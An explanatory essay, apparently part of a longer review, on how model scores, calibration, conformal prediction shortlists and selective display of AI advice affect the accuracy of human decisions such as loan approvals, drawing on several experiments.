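| Score | Officer's view | Applicants | Number who repay | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Doubts them | 50 | 5 | Deny |
| 40% | Likes them | 50 | 35 | Approve |
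| 60% | Doubts them | 50 | 40 | Approve |
| 60% | Likes them | 50 | 20 | Deny |

Both scores are calibrated, and the officer's opinion is also informative, since 55 of the 100 people she likes repay, compared with 45 of the 100 she doubts. The best decisions would be right 150 times, but they would require her to deny the applicants she likes and approve the ones she doubts among those with a score of 60%. If she becomes more willing to approve as either the score or her own opinion improves, the best she can do is deny only the people who look bad on both counts, which makes her right 140 times.

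The computer scientists Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez wrote *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which gives a condition that rules out this problem. Let a be the model's confidence that the applicant will repay and h the officer's own confidence before she sees it. The two are aligned if

P(repays | a, h) ≤ P(repays | a′, h′) whenever a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

The condition requires that if both the model and the officer rate one applicant at least as highly as another, that applicant is at least as likely to repay. The data in the table violate this by as much as 40 percentage points, because among applicants with a score of 60%, 80% of those the officer doubts repay and only 40% of those she likes do. When the condition holds, approving more readily as either the model's or the officer's confidence rises can produce the best possible decisions. If no violation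 is larger than α and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy of this kind loses at most 2.5α in accuracy.

A lender can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately for each level of the officer's confidence. In the example, the officer would see 10% or 70% instead of 40%, and 80% or 40% instead of 60%, depending on what she thought. An officer who approved everyone above 50% would then be right 150 times. But the lender has to record her view before showing her the score, and it needs outcomes for every combination of view and score. The adjusted score then already includes her opinion, so a computer could apply the cut-off without consulting her again.

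Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the condition in existing data on 471 Americans who did four tasks with a model's help. Assisted people outperformed the model only at recognising cities in photographs, the task where the condition came closest to holding. In the task most like lending, judging from demographic data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, the condition failed by up to 30 percentage points. Assisted people correctly ranked 79.9% of pairs of one high earner and one low earner, compared with 77.3% for people alone and 80.0% for the model. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that alignment matters.

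### Guessing cards with an adjusted model

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 people, 302 of whom only supplied data for adjusting the model. Each of the 24 rounds used a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the model's calibrated estimate and could revise both answers.

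Three groups of about 100 people used the same model but saw different selections of cards. Suppose a pile is 60% red and the model puts the chance of red at 46%. In the first group, the software chose cards that made the pile look more like the model's estimate, so participants would see about 7 red cards out of 21 on average. In the second, it exaggerated the difference between the pile and the estimate, and they would see about 17. The third group saw a fair sample, with about 13. Alignment was worst in the first group, where the largest violation was 20 points, compared with 10 and 6 in the others.

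When participants had first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the right one. This is a large effect, but we can learn little from it about how to display a score, because the researchers changed the cards, not the model's percentages. In the first group, the cards and the model tended to be wrong in the same direction, so the model was less useful for correcting a bad guess. The theory doesn't explain much of the gap either, because the best accuracy anyone could reach by responding consistently to both confidence levels was nearly the same in every group.

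A fourth group saw cards chosen as in the first group, but with the model's percentages adjusted for each of four levels of the participant's confidence. A lender could make this adjustment in practice. It reduced the largest violation from 20 points to 12, and participants chose the more likely colour about two percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer adjustment, based on more data, to help more.

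### Can a less accurate model help more?

A model's confidence is also more useful if it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% means confidence doesn't help tell them apart, and 100% means it separates them perfectly.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked 110 people to watch short animations of coloured dots and name the most common of four colours. Participants then saw a simulated model's answer and its confidence, and could change their own. Each person worked with one of five models for 100 rounds and learned the correct answer after every round.

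| Model alone | Separation of right from wrong answers | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People who used the least accurate model did better than people who used any of three more accurate ones. They could follow it when its confidence was high and rely on themselves otherwise. Someone who did this perfectly would be right in the 55% of rounds where the model was right and in 57% of the rest, or about 81% overall. When the model's confidence carried no information, people could do little better than follow it every time.

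A lender can't expect such a striking result from a model that only predicts whether applicants will repay. When there are four colours to choose from, an answer can be probably wrong without it being clear which other colour is right. But if an applicant probably won't repay, the model should predict default instead. A calibrated yes-or-no model that is right 55% of the time can score at most 59% on the separation measure, by giving 100% confidence in a tenth of cases and 50% in the rest.

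Separation still matters among models of equal accuracy. Suppose one credit model scores every applicant at either 40% or 60%, while another scores a fifth of applicants at 0% or 100% and the rest at 50%. Both are right 60% of the time. A loan officer who is also right 60% of the time, using independent information, gains no accuracy from the first model. With the second, she can follow the 0% and 100% scores and decide the other cases herself, which makes her right 68% of the time.

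### Building a shortlist

A prediction set is a shortlist of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The usual method, called conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Take a model that gives a probability to every possible answer, and set aside cases with known answers that the model didn't learn from.
2. For each of these cases, note the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
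3. Find the bar that 95% of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for the limited number of cases.
4. For each new case, list every answer whose probability reaches the bar.

Suppose the cutoff is 10%. If the model gives a photograph a 92% chance of showing a dog, the list contains only "dog". If it gives 45% to dog, 30% to cat and 15% to bear, the list contains all three. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, about 95% of the lists overall will include the true answer, but the rate may be lower for some kinds of case.

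The length of the list acts as a form of granularity. With 16 possible answers, full disclosure would mean showing 16 percentages. A shortlist leaves out the percentages, but its length still shows how uncertain the model is, ranging from a single definite answer to all 16 when none can be ruled out.

With only two possible answers, a shortlist divides scores into three bands. If the shortlist includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%, a repayment score above 70% produces "will repay", a score below 30% produces "will default", and anything in between produces both.

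### Making people choose from the list

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed requiring people to choose from the shortlist, so that they don't need to judge when to trust it. Shorter lists make the choice easier but omit the true answer more often, and anyone who must choose from a list without the true answer will be wrong. This danger is greatest for people who would have found the answer alone, and *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes later work on it.

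Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested shortlists on 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about distorted photographs from 16 categories. People who had to choose from the shortlist were more accurate, at every competitive threshold, than those who could select "Other" and give a different answer.

When people were free to answer outside the shortlist, they sometimes gave the correct answer even though the list had left it out. More often, they gave a wrong answer when the correct one was listed. Some of those wrong answers were probably also on the list, so requiring people to choose from it would not have prevented them.

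The model alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) reused data from this experiment. They found that, on a subset of the photographs, people were right about 85% of the time with 95% lists and about 77% without help. So these lists brought people up to roughly the model's overall accuracy, with no clear sign that people did better than the model.

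In principle, a well-tuned shortlist should do at least as well on average as the better of the person and the model. The designer can cut the list to one option, which leaves the decision to the model, or include every option, which leaves it to the person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) gives a guarantee of this kind for shortlists of actions and tests them in a simple game about fighting wildfires. Its results suggest that people using such lists can do better than either the model or people alone, but one simple game is little evidence about other decisions.

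### Does the length of the list matter?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to work without help, with the model's top three answers, or with a list of varying length. Both kinds of list contained the true answer about equally often, and people could ignore them. The tasks were to recognise objects, identify emotions in online comments, and classify names in sentences.

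Lists of varying length made people more accurate than lists of three did in all three tasks. They helped most when they contained a single answer, so part of their advantage came from easy cases in which people saw only one option. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with lists of varying length and 55.4% with lists of three, but the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. Assisted people outperformed the model only at recognising objects, where people without help already did better.

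*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best shortlist may leave out the answer the model rates most probable. In one example, three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The person choosing never confuses the second with the third but often confuses either with the first. They are right 49% of the time when they see all three answers and 60% when they see only the last two. The standard method would never produce that shortlist, because it always adds the most probable answers first. De Toni and colleagues propose a method that accounts for which answers people tend to confuse, but they tested it only on simulated choices.

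These experiments show that some shortlists work better than others, but none compared a shortlist with the model's probabilities.

### Learning when to show anything

Giacchetta and colleagues trained a system to decide when to show people a model's advice. It uses past decisions made with and without the advice to estimate, for each new case,

value of showing = chance of a mistake without it − chance of a mistake with it.

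It then shows the advice only where this value is positive, starting with the largest values if it can show advice only a limited number of times.

In a test of the system, 545 people each classified either 20 photographs, with a prediction set as advice, or 20 emails, with the model's label of legitimate or fraudulent. Some participants chose when to see the advice, and the system chose for the others. Participants could receive advice on at most 6 or 14 of the 20 cases.

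| Task | Participant chose when | System chose when |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 77% | 80% |
| Emails | 83% | 82% |

The gain for photographs was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the difference for emails was not. People followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% when the system showed it unprompted. If the system had imposed the model's label each time it showed one, accuracy on emails would have been 85%.

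The experiment had no group that always saw the advice, so it can't show whether selective disclosure is better than full disclosure, but the earlier data used to build the system suggest it may be. For emails, people had been right about 79% of the time without the model's label and 76% with it. Showing the label only when the system chose to would have raised accuracy to about 81%. A definite binary signal can therefore make people less accurate, even though one helped the loan specialists.

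### From photographs to loans

When the only options are to approve or deny, making officers choose from a shortlist means that the model decides the clear cases and officers decide the rest without seeing individual scores. Fact-checkers were more accurate under a similar arrangement than when they saw every exact score and made every decision. That result is more relevant to lenders than any of the photograph experiments, although it didn't involve loan officers either.

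Experiments with card games and photographs also leave out two of the main difficulties in lending. The researchers knew the right answer in every case, so they could adjust the model's confidence or set the threshold using a complete record. A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it made (the selective-labels problem), so a list that contains the true outcome for 95% of past borrowers may do so less often for the kinds of applicants the lender used to reject. Participants also had no sales targets and no personal ties to what they were judging. If a loan officer's stated confidence partly reflects how much she wants to approve a loan, a score adjusted to fit that confidence may become unreliable when her incentives change.

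Shortlists might be more useful for choosing the size, interest rate and term of a loan, where there are many options. But a lender can't build the list with the four steps above, because the records don't show the right credit line for each borrower. It would need to estimate the profit from terms it never offered, as Chen and colleagues had to at the Chinese lender.
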